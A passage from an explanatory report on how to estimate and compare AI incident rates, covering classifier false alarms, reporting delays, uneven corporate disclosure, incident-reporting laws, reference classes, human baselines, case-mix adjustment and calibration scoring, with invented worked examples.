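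Shared coverage makes the estimate too low, so the result from two news-based sources is best treated as a rough minimum. But the estimate can also be too high. If one source draws only on the English-language press and the other only on the Spanish-language press, few incidents will appear in both, however complete each list is. The estimate also rises if an evaluator fails to recognise the same incident under two titles. Spotting only 8 of the 12 matches, for example, would give an estimate of 300 incidents.

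Capture-recapture also can't count incidents that had no chance of entering either list, such as the job applicant's unexplained rejection. Pairing a news database with a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as hospital records or insurance claims, would therefore be much better than pairing it with a second news database.

### Removing duplicates and false alarms

Records can also overstate harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for incidents involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were repeated coverage of the same cases or articles about chatbots in general. Removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Compulsory reports need checking too, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, screened crash reports before comparing driverless cars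 with human drivers.

People can check 77 entries by hand, but a company with millions of conversations needs a *classifier*, a program that flags the ones that look harmful. The classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of real incidents it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. In an invented example, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million conversations, of which 0.15% are real incidents.

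| | Real incidents | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| **Total** | **1,500** | **998,500** | **1,000,000** |

The classifier flags about 1.13% of conversations, more than seven times the true incident rate, and only 12% of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that false alarms far outnumber real incidents.

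False alarms also hide changes in the true rate. If the true rate doubled to 0.30%, the share of flagged conversations would rise only from 1.13% to 1.27%. A company that published the number of flags could therefore report a 12% increase when harm had doubled.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave a correction in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978). Write *p* for the true rate, *f* for the share flagged, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity. The flags consist of real incidents that the classifier caught and harmless cases that it got wrong:

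**f = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)**

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives f = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1), and solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

**p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015**

This recovers the true 0.15%, but only because the example supplies the exact specificity. If the evaluator assumed a specificity of 98.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.04%. At 99.1% it would be 0.26%, and at 98.8% it would be negative, which is impossible. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity changes the result far more here than an error of ten points in sensitivity. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would only move the corrected rate to 0.17%.

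Few evaluators will know the specificity that precisely. Someone who tested the classifier on 1,000 harmless conversations would expect 10 false alarms but could easily get 4 or 17 by chance, and the corrected rate could then range from below zero to about 0.8%. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones, because a classifier that rarely flags recipe requests by mistake may often wrongly flag song lyrics or crime fiction.

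For rare incidents, it is usually better to have people read a random sample of the flags, which doesn't require knowing the specificity. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 119 real incidents. Scaling up to all 11,335 flags gives about 1,350, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity to account for missed incidents gives 1,500. The sampling error is modest, giving a range of roughly 0.12% to 0.18% for the incident rate.

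Sensitivity remains difficult to measure because reviewers have to find incidents the classifier missed. Only about one in 6,600 unflagged conversations is a real incident, so a reviewer could read thousands without finding any. Reviewers also disagree with one another, as OpenAI's clinicians did.

### Reporting delay

Many incidents enter a record long after they happen, so the most recent months look safer than they were. For the driverless-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days. Their fitted curve implies a median of only about 17 days, so most reports come fairly soon and a few very late ones raise the mean. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay has been one day, and about 98% have entered within four months.

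*Nowcasting* corrects for delays in recording incidents by dividing each recent count by the share of incidents normally recorded in the time that has passed. The invented example below shows a record at the end of September, assuming 20 incidents happened every month.

| Month | Usual share entered by now | In the record | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 75% | 15 | 20 |
| August | 60% | 12 | 20 |
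| September | 40% | 8 | 20 |

The uncorrected record shows incidents falling by almost half in two months, although nothing has changed. The correction magnifies chance variation, because each additional September report adds 2.5 incidents to the estimate. Abraham and colleagues allowed a correction of up to fivefold for the latest month of deepfake data, and at that limit each additional report would add five.

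Nowcasting also assumes that present delays resemble past ones. If editors work through a backlog or speed up, it will overestimate the number of recent incidents. A simpler safeguard is to compare years at the same age, for example the 2025 count as it stood at the end of 2025 with the 2024 count as it stood at the end of 2024. This still requires editors to have worked at a similar pace in both years, and neither method accounts for incidents that nobody reports.

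### When the more careful company looks worse

Differences in reporting between companies can be more misleading than missing reports overall. In this invented example, Company A has safer AI and better monitoring.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents per million uses | 10 | 30 |
| Share found and disclosed | 80% | 10% |
| **Disclosed incidents per million uses** | **8** | **3** |

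Anyone who compared the disclosed rates would choose Company B, whose AI is three times as dangerous. If customers and regulators made this mistake regularly, Company A could improve its reputation by monitoring less.

Fines can make under-reporting worse, because people are reluctant to report voluntarily to an agency that might fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine American industries and finds that few systems are meant both for learning from incidents and for punishing those responsible. The aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can promise anonymity and some legal protection.

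High reporting rates are possible. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States enter the regulator's records. At least ten other reporting systems there supplement the main one. AI incidents are harder to notice than these collisions, but several reporting channels would still help because users, hospitals and developers each see different failures.

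Companies can be compared fairly only if they define an incident the same way. If one counts near misses and the other only injuries, no later adjustment will make their figures comparable. The evaluator then needs to know what share of incidents each company detects. An auditor could plant 200 known failures in each company's logs, without telling the people who monitor them, and count how many they find. If Company A found 160 and Company B found 20, their detection rates would be 80% and 10%. Dividing their disclosed incident rates of 8 and 3 by those percentages would recover the true rates of 10 and 30, provided both companies disclosed everything they found. The auditor would have to check that by comparing each company's internal log with what it published. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the corrected rates too low.

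When an audit gives only a range for the share of incidents a company finds and discloses, the evaluator can still calculate bounds on the true rate. Suppose Company A finds and discloses between 60% and 90% of its incidents, and Company B between 5% and 20%. Company A's true rate is then between about 9 and 13 per million uses, and Company B's is between 15 and 60. Company A is safer even in the least favourable case, although it disclosed more incidents. If Company B's share could be as high as 40%, the lower bound on its true rate would drop to 7.5 and the evaluator could no longer rank the two.

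### Who must report AI incidents by law

Mandatory reporting could reduce these differences between companies. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report incidents.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for systems it supervises | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
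| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches, loss of control | State government | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | State government | January 2027 |

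A *provider* develops an AI system, a *deployer* uses it, and *frontier developers* build the most capable models. The later European dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems in listed fields moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These fields include employment, education and biometrics, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the postponed duties in its account of the provisional agreement.

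Systems that were on the market before December 2027 will generally come under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them later. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The first European reports will therefore mostly cover newer systems. They will probably also raise the number of known incidents sharply, whether or not harm increases.

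The American laws are narrower. They cover only the most extreme events, so neither would apply to a chatbot that gave one teenager dangerous advice. California has also set up a hotline for reports from the public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state law requires public disclosure, and that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. Researchers outside government may therefore see little of this information. Wei and Heim also list China and South Korea as having reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, though China's mandate covers "illegal content" rather than incidents.

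Neither Mengesha and colleagues nor Wei and Heim mention any requirement in the EU, California or New York laws to report exposure alongside incidents. The closest provision is Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data about them after release. That data might include how often people use a system, but the article doesn't specify a method of analysis. California does require driverless car companies to report both their collisions and the miles they drive. Without a similar rule for other AI systems, regulators will receive incident counts that they can't turn into rates.

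## Choosing the reference class and the human baseline

To judge whether an incident rate is high or low, an evaluator has to choose which cases to compare it with and which people's results to use as the baseline. Either choice can reverse the conclusion.

### One case, many base rates

A *reference class* is the set of cases whose base rate an evaluator uses to judge the system. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn pointed out that anything has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. An outcome may be common in one class and rare in another, so the same case has several base rates. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

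Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those attending were former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was there, and he is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we treat him as an attendee, 10% as a former Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (These particular figures do give Alfred away. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so the one person in both groups must have paid. Real records are seldom so helpful.)

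Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, and not only those that define it as a frequency. He concludes that the basic kind of probability is conditional, meaning the probability of one thing given another. On this view, "the probability that the system fails" is incomplete without a condition such as "in cases of this kind".

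Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about judgements that cover many cases. Suppose one model predicts that 4% of a group of 5,000 loans will default and another predicts 9%. The outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong, and its owner can correct it. Two models corrected this way can't keep disagreeing about a large share of cases. This helps with judging a system's whole record if outcomes are available, but the choice of class for a single incident, such as one fatal crash, remains partly arbitrary.

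### Choosing and reporting a class

Suppose a bank in one city lets an AI system approve loans to restaurants, and 6% of those loans default. The bank's records of loans that people approved offer four reference classes (all figures are invented). The *rate ratio* is the system's default rate divided by the human one, so a ratio above 1 means the AI did worse than people.

| Loans approved by people | Number | Default rate | Rate ratio |
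|---|---|---|---|
| Small businesses, whole country | 200,000 | 4% | 1.5 |
| Small businesses, this city | 3,000 | 5% | 1.2 |
| Restaurants, whole country | 12,000 | 9% | 0.67 |
| Restaurants, this city | 25 | 8% | 0.75 |

The AI looks 50% worse than people or a third better, depending on the row.

The reference class should fit the decision. If the bank is deciding whether the AI should keep approving restaurant loans, the records of dentists and plumbers are of little use, though they would matter if the bank were deciding whether to lend to restaurants at all.

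The cases should also be similar in the ways that affect the outcome. Here the type of business matters more than the city, because restaurants default more than twice as often as small businesses in general, while the city raises the default rate by only one percentage point.

The more similar a reference class is, the less data it tends to have. Roth and Tolbert note that a class of people identical to a given person in every way would be empty. The most similar class in the table has only 25 loans and two defaults. With one default more or fewer, the rate ratio would be 0.5 or 1.5. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which here is restaurants in the whole country.

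The bank can go slightly further by using data from the broader classes. Small businesses in the city default 1.25 times as often as those in the country. If the same ratio holds for restaurants, their expected default rate in the city is 11.25% (9% × 1.25), and the AI's rate ratio is 0.53. The bank should state that it is assuming the ratio for small businesses applies to restaurants.

The evaluator should choose the reference class before seeing the system's results. Anyone who already knows the results can pick a class that makes the AI look good or bad, then find a plausible reason for the choice. If the results are already out, someone who hasn't seen them should choose.

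When no reference class is clearly right, it is better to report several, say which is the main comparison and why, and state whether the verdict depends on the choice. The bank could write that the AI's loans default less often than restaurant loans nationally but more often than small-business loans in general, and that the local restaurant record is too short to add much. Averaging the four ratios would give 1.03, which doesn't describe any actual group of loans.

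### Which people to compare with

The choice of people to compare an AI system with matters as much as the choice of cases. There are at least six possible human baselines, counting having nobody do the task, and each is useful for a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The average practitioner | Would failures rise or fall if the AI replaced people across the whole field? |
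| A competent and attentive practitioner | Does the AI do as well as someone doing the job properly? |
| The best expert | How far is the AI from the best that people can do? |
| Whoever would otherwise do the task | Are the people who depend on this service better off with the AI? |
| Nobody | Is the AI better than no service? |
| A person working with the AI | Should the AI work alone? |

The first two can be far apart. Average drivers, for instance, include the drunk and the drowsy.

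Medical studies show that how well AI compares with doctors depends on which doctors are chosen. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) combined studies published up to June 2024. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI models, while non-experts were only 0.6 points more accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those models are now old, but newer ones can also fall between two groups of doctors. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems* (2026) tested doctors and three AI models on 61 questions about childhood rashes. Copilot got 44 right, above the median for residents (41) and below the median for specialists (46). ChatGPT and Gemini scored above both medians.

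For a decision about deployment, the most useful baseline is usually whoever would otherwise do the task, so the same AI system could improve care in one clinic and worsen it in another. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that eight compared the AI only with the correct answers, and only two with standard care. Another of the studies compared an AI system with local radiologists. The AI found 70 of the 76 patients who had the disease, and the radiologists found 25. But the AI raised 198 false alarms among 3,629 healthy patients, compared with 25 for the radiologists. Whether the clinic's patients would be better off with the AI depends on how much harm a missed case and a false alarm would each do.

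In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), Kenyan clinicians and five AI models answered written cases from local primary care. The clinicians had an estimated 11% chance of a high-quality rating for avoiding omissions of critical information, while every model had a chance above 90%. These clinicians are closer to the real alternative to AI than professors at a teaching hospital would be. But a written test rewards thorough answers, and clinicians may do things for patients that they don't write down.

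If the alternative is no service, a count of errors would always favour doing nothing, so the evaluator has to compare outcomes for people who have the service with outcomes for similar people who don't.

Deciding whether a person should work with the AI takes two comparisons. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, point out that a joint workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Write *T* for the quality of the joint result on a task, *H* for what the person would have achieved alone and *A* for what the AI would have achieved alone:

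**gain over the person = average of (T − H)**

**gain over the AI = average of (T − A)**

Both gains have to be positive, or above whatever minimum the organisation sets. But a hospital or software company records only *T*. To estimate the others, it has to have a person redo some tasks without the AI, and the AI redo some without a person. Khosravi and Huo propose picking these tasks at random, with a higher probability if the missing result is hard to predict or the comparison is harder to settle, and a lower one if the task is expensive to repeat. They first predict the missing results from a small pilot of all three arrangements, then use the repeated tasks to correct the predictions. If only one task in five of a certain kind is repeated, each correction counts five times, because it also represents the four tasks that nobody repeated.

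In a reanalysis of six clinical settings, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone in all six. But in a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, humans and AI working together did better than either alone.

Many studies make only the first comparison. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases twice, the second time with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mid-career doctors improved from 42% to 69% and senior doctors from 59% to 83%. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same cases a second time. These percentages also don't show whether doctors using the model did better than the model would have done alone.

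### Adjusting for the case mix

Even when an AI is compared with the right people, the comparison is unfair if those people handle harder cases than the AI does. The *case mix* is the proportion of easy and hard cases. Organisations often give AI the routine work and leave the rest to people, as in this invented example.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases handled by AI | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
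| AI failures | 90 (1%) | 100 (10%) | 190 (1.9%) |
| Cases handled by people | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Human failures | 8 (0.8%) | 720 (8%) | 728 (7.3%) |

The AI fails more often than people on both easy and hard cases. Overall, people fail almost four times as often as the AI, but only because nine tenths of the AI's cases are easy. This kind of reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*, after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

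One remedy is to ask how many failures people would have had on the AI's cases:

**expected failures = 9,000 × 0.8% + 1,000 × 8% = 72 + 80 = 152**

**actual / expected = 190 / 152 = 1.25**

The AI had 25% more failures than people would have had on the same mix. This method is *indirect standardisation*, which hospitals use to compare their death rates. *Direct standardisation* instead applies each side's failure rates to one common case mix. On the people's cases, the AI would have had 910 failures (1,000 × 1% + 9,000 × 10%), also 1.25 times the people's 728.

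The two methods agree here because the AI is 25% worse on both kinds of case. If it were better on one kind and worse on the other, they could disagree. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two equally good hospitals of 5,000 patients each. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, while the rates expected from national data are 6% and 2%.

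| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Non-urgent patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual deaths | 190 | 160 |
| Expected deaths | 140 | 260 |
| **Actual / expected** | **1.36** | **0.62** |

Hospital A appears to be more than twice as dangerous, although a given patient would have the same chance of dying in either. Indirect standardisation compares each hospital fairly with national rates for its own mix of patients, but the two hospitals' ratios can't be compared with each other. The same is true of two AI systems' ratios against human performance. Direct standardisation avoids this problem but needs enough cases of every kind from each system, because a failure rate based on five cases is very unreliable.

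Pouw and colleagues found that the distortion was small in 61 Dutch hospitals. Giving every hospital the average share of urgent patients changed its ratio by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and no hospital moved into or out of the groups that did significantly better or worse than expected.

The problem could be larger for AI, because AI systems and people often have difficulty with different kinds of cases. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that advise patients, found that the most capable systems did better on patients with several conditions and many medicines than on patients with one condition. Weaker systems did worse on the complicated patients. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis* (2025), AI models got some cases wrong that specialists got right, and vice versa. An evaluator should therefore publish the failure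 rates for each kind of case alongside any overall ratio.

Adjustment also depends on who labels the cases. In the invented example, reclassifying 1,000 of the AI's easy cases as hard would raise the expected number of failures from 152 to 224 and lower the ratio from 1.25 to 0.85. The AI would then look safer than people, even though its number of failures had not changed. The people who label cases should therefore not know who handled them or how they turned out.

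Two labels may also be too few. If an AI system passes a case to a person whenever it is struggling, the hard cases it keeps will be the mildest ones, and adjusting for "hard" won't remove the difference. More detailed adjustment helps. For example, *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) statistically adjusts its analysis of AI agents' safety for the underlying language model, the task and the command number, but warns that unmeasured differences could still explain some of the results. The most reliable solution is to give people and the AI the same cases, or to assign cases to them at random.

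### The quality of human baselines in AI evaluation

It is easier to give AI systems and people the same cases in a test than at work, and most human baselines for AI come from tests. Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that these baselines are often too weak, or too poorly described, to support claims that AI outperforms people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found a human baseline in only 146 of 451 entries, or about a third.

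**Sample size.** *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build useful AI agents, had two people attempt each task. *AwarenessBench* (2026) used 36 people, 12 each from high schools, PhD programmes and IT jobs. Small samples are risky because people vary so much. When eight clinicians in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) sorted the same 30 patients by risk, their agreement with the reference answers ranged from a kappa of 0.15, barely better than chance, to 0.93, nearly perfect. An evaluator who recruited only two of the eight could have found AI better or worse than clinicians, depending on which two they chose.

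**Recruitment.** *PICon* (2026) recruited its 63 participants by *snowball sampling*, in which participants bring in people they know, and stopped when the averages stabilized. Stable averages show that the sample is large enough, but they can still be wrong when participants are recruited through acquaintances. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That suits the paper's aim of comparing AI with human abilities in general, but it would be a poor baseline for the safety of an AI radiologist, because hospitals use trained specialists to read X-rays.

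A human baseline makes an AI system look better than it is if the people in it have no reason to try hard. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills that could be misused, hired qualified biologists, gave them up to five hours per task and paid $200 for each task they finished. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 online workers £15 an hour, and they spent about three minutes on each item. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests social behaviour in games, also paid by the hour and lists the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation.

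*GAIN* (2026) gave people the same instructions as the AI models, except that they clicked a button instead of typing an answer. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, gave its 24 experts the same computing power, time and coding assistant as the AI, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Rules on AI help differ widely. ABC-Bench banned it and checked screenshots, whereas AppSci-Bench let people use Claude Code. The online workers could also use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. When a test allows AI help, its "human" score measures a person working with AI, and an evaluator who takes it for the score of a person alone will probably set the bar too high.

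The human baseline depends on how individual results are combined. TasteVal uses the best human attempt at each task. If two experts each fail 20% of the time, independently, the better of their two attempts fails only 4% of the time. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the majority vote of people who answered case questions on the medical website Medscape. A majority vote can be much more accurate than any of the voters. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Neither baseline gives the failure rate of an individual whom a patient might see.

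Some studies discard failed attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) measured how long people take to solve problems and used only the 495 successful attempts out of 733. That makes sense for timing, but calculating a failure rate also requires the other 238 attempts.

Researchers sometimes borrow human results from earlier studies to save money. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) did this for six tasks. In one, a team had to work out which driver caused a car crash. Every leading AI model chose the right driver, compared with 93% of human groups in the original study. A difference in how the two studies ran the task could explain a gap that small.

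A weak human baseline usually makes AI look safer, because people appear to fail more than they would in a fair test. But when the test measures a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, a weak baseline makes the AI look more dangerous than it is, because the AI can beat it more easily. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. It also asks developers who have no human baseline to explain why.

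Even a well-run test measures people who know they are being watched and who work for only a few hours. Their failure rate is probably closer to an attentive practitioner's than to the average over a year of night shifts and interruptions. Comparing it with an AI system's incident rate in everyday use would therefore be unfair to the AI.

### The objection to human standards

Some people reject human failure rates altogether as a standard for machines. One reason is that AI can fail in ways that people don't. In the cardiovascular study, five of the 11 AI models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled score, but several models confused the lowest risk level with the highest, which none of the clinicians did. Another reason is that many organisations use the same model, so one flaw can harm patients in 1,000 hospitals at once, whereas a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients.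 And a manufacturer can often fix a machine, so it seems wrong to excuse a preventable failure because people fail too.

Either an AI system does a task, people do it, or it doesn't get done, and each option has its own failures. Rejecting an AI system because it harms 50 people is a mistake if the people who would replace it would harm 100 and all else is equal.

This reply is convincing, but only if the comparison includes how bad the failures are. Suppose that in 10,000 cases people make 100 minor errors, while an AI system makes 60 minor errors and 5 severe ones (invented numbers). The AI has fewer errors, 65 against 100. If a severe error is *w* times as bad as a minor one, the total harm is equal when:

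**60 + 5w = 100, so w = 8**

If a severe error is more than eight times as bad as a minor one (*w* > 8), people are the safer choice. Two evaluators could agree on every count and still disagree about the AI because one sets *w* above eight and the other sets it below. Failures that hit many places at once need similar treatment, because an average rate doesn't show whether 50 harms happened over a year or in one afternoon.

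Judging preventable failures also involves comparing alternatives, since one option is the same AI system with the flaw fixed. If a cheap safeguard would prevent half the system's failures, being safer than people is no reason to leave it out. If the fix would take two years, the evaluator has to compare the harm from using the flawed system in the meantime with the harm from relying on people. How much safer than people a system should be before anyone deploys it depends on more than the failure rates.

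## Judging decisions whose outcomes are uncertain

A doctor sends home a patient with chest pain, who has a heart attack that night. A record of failures would include the case, but the doctor may have decided correctly. Suppose one in a hundred such patients has a heart attack, and keeping all hundred in hospital would do more harm than good. About one in every hundred patients sent home will then have a heart attack, even if the doctor, or an AI system making the same decisions, always decides correctly. An evaluator has to separate bad decisions from bad luck, and much of the evidence on how to do that comes from medicine.

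### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. Each student read a version in which the operation succeeded and a version in which the man died, several cases apart and in either order. They rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the physician faced the same odds in both.

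Across seven pairs of cases, good outcomes raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, but still gave higher ratings to the decisions that had turned out well.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Another experiment ruled this out by using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

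In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. This gap is larger than the original one, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer. Unlike the students, most of these people thought outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too. Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough, and it is safer to withhold it until they have judged the decision.

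Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can suggest that the decision-maker ignored a warning the evaluator doesn't know about. The outcomes of many similar decisions also reveal unknown probabilities, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually reveals how many are red. A single death is weak evidence about an AI system's judgement if the evaluator can see the information the system had, but the results of 2,000 decisions can be strong evidence.

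### Comparing stated risks with events

Some AI systems give a probability with each decision, which makes them easier to judge. For example, a hypothetical system sends home 2,000 patients and estimates that each has a 1% risk of a serious event. If those estimates are right, about 20 patients should have one. The *observed-over-expected ratio* is the observed number of events divided by the expected number.

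| Serious events | Observed / expected | Chance of at least this many if the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.1 | About 36% |
| 45 | 2.25 | About 1 in a million |

Twenty-two events are no evidence of a fault, even though a newspaper could interview 22 families. A count of 45 shows that the risk was higher than the system stated, unless the events were connected, for example because one contaminated drug harmed many of the patients.

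The 45 events don't prove that sending the patients home was wrong, because discharge might still have been the best choice at a risk of 2.25%. A ratio far below 1 would also be a warning. If only 8 patients had a serious event, the system would be overestimating the risk and might be keeping other patients in hospital unnecessarily.

The calculation also works when the stated risks differ, because the expected number of events is the sum of the individual probabilities. But overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the total. The next table groups 1,000 patients by the risk that another invented system gave them.

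| Stated risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 48 | 8% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 42 | 42% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **150** | **150** | **15%** |

The overall ratio is exactly 1, but the patients with the lowest stated risk had 60% more events than expected. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and checking it requires sorting cases into groups like these, called *bins*. With real data, the evaluator has to choose bins wide enough to contain a reasonable number of events.

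Treatment can make a well-calibrated system look wrong. If doctors responded to the 60% warnings and prevented 18 events, the stated risks in the bottom group may have been correct. The evaluator should find out whether the stated risk assumes treatment, and whether doctors acted on it.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, grades probabilities with a single number:

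**Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a system gives four patients risks of 10%, 10%, 20% and 80%, and the last two have a serious event:

**[(0.1 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)²] / 4 = 0.70 / 4 = 0.175**

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who stated 50% every time would score 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a patient's true risk is 20%, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 0% gives 0.20 and stating 50% gives 0.25.

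Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the score has three parts:

**Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty**

*Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between the stated risk and the observed rate in each bin. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each bin's observed rate and the overall rate, so it is high when the system separates patients who will have an event from those who won't. *Uncertainty* is the overall rate multiplied by one minus itself, and depends only on the patients. For the 1,000 patients above:

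**miscalibration = 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.08)² + 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.20)² + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.42)² = 0.0038**

**resolution = 0.6 × (0.08 − 0.15)² + 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.15)² + 0.1 × (0.42 − 0.15)² = 0.0110**

**uncertainty = 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275**

**Brier score = 0.0038 − 0.0110 + 0.1275 = 0.1203**

A second system might give every one of these patients a risk of 15%, the base rate. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 15% of them do have an event, and an evaluator who looked only at calibration would choose it over the first system. But it would be useless to a doctor deciding whom to keep in hospital, because it gives every patient the same risk. Its resolution is zero, and its Brier score is 0.1275, slightly worse than the first system's.

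Miscalibration is usually easier to fix than poor resolution, which requires better information or a better model. If the first system's developer replaced "5%" with "8%" and "60%" with "42%", the system's score would improve to 0.1165, though it would still sort patients the same way.

Brier scores are comparable only when they are computed on the same patients. At a hospital where 1% of patients have a serious event, a system that always predicts a 1% risk would score 0.0099. That looks far better than 0.1203, but only because the hospital's patients are at lower risk.

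### Missed cases and false alarms

Many systems give only a verdict, such as "disease" or "no disease", and can be wrong in two ways. A *missed case* is a sick patient the system labels healthy, and a *false alarm* is a healthy patient it labels sick. In the previous section's comparison with local radiologists, the AI missed fewer sick patients than the radiologists (6 versus 51) but raised more false alarms (198 versus 25).

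The radiologists missed more than eight times as many cases as the AI, while the AI raised about eight times as many false alarms as the radiologists. Adding the errors together gives 204 for the AI and 76 for the radiologists, but that gives an unnecessary follow-up test the same weight as an untreated disease.

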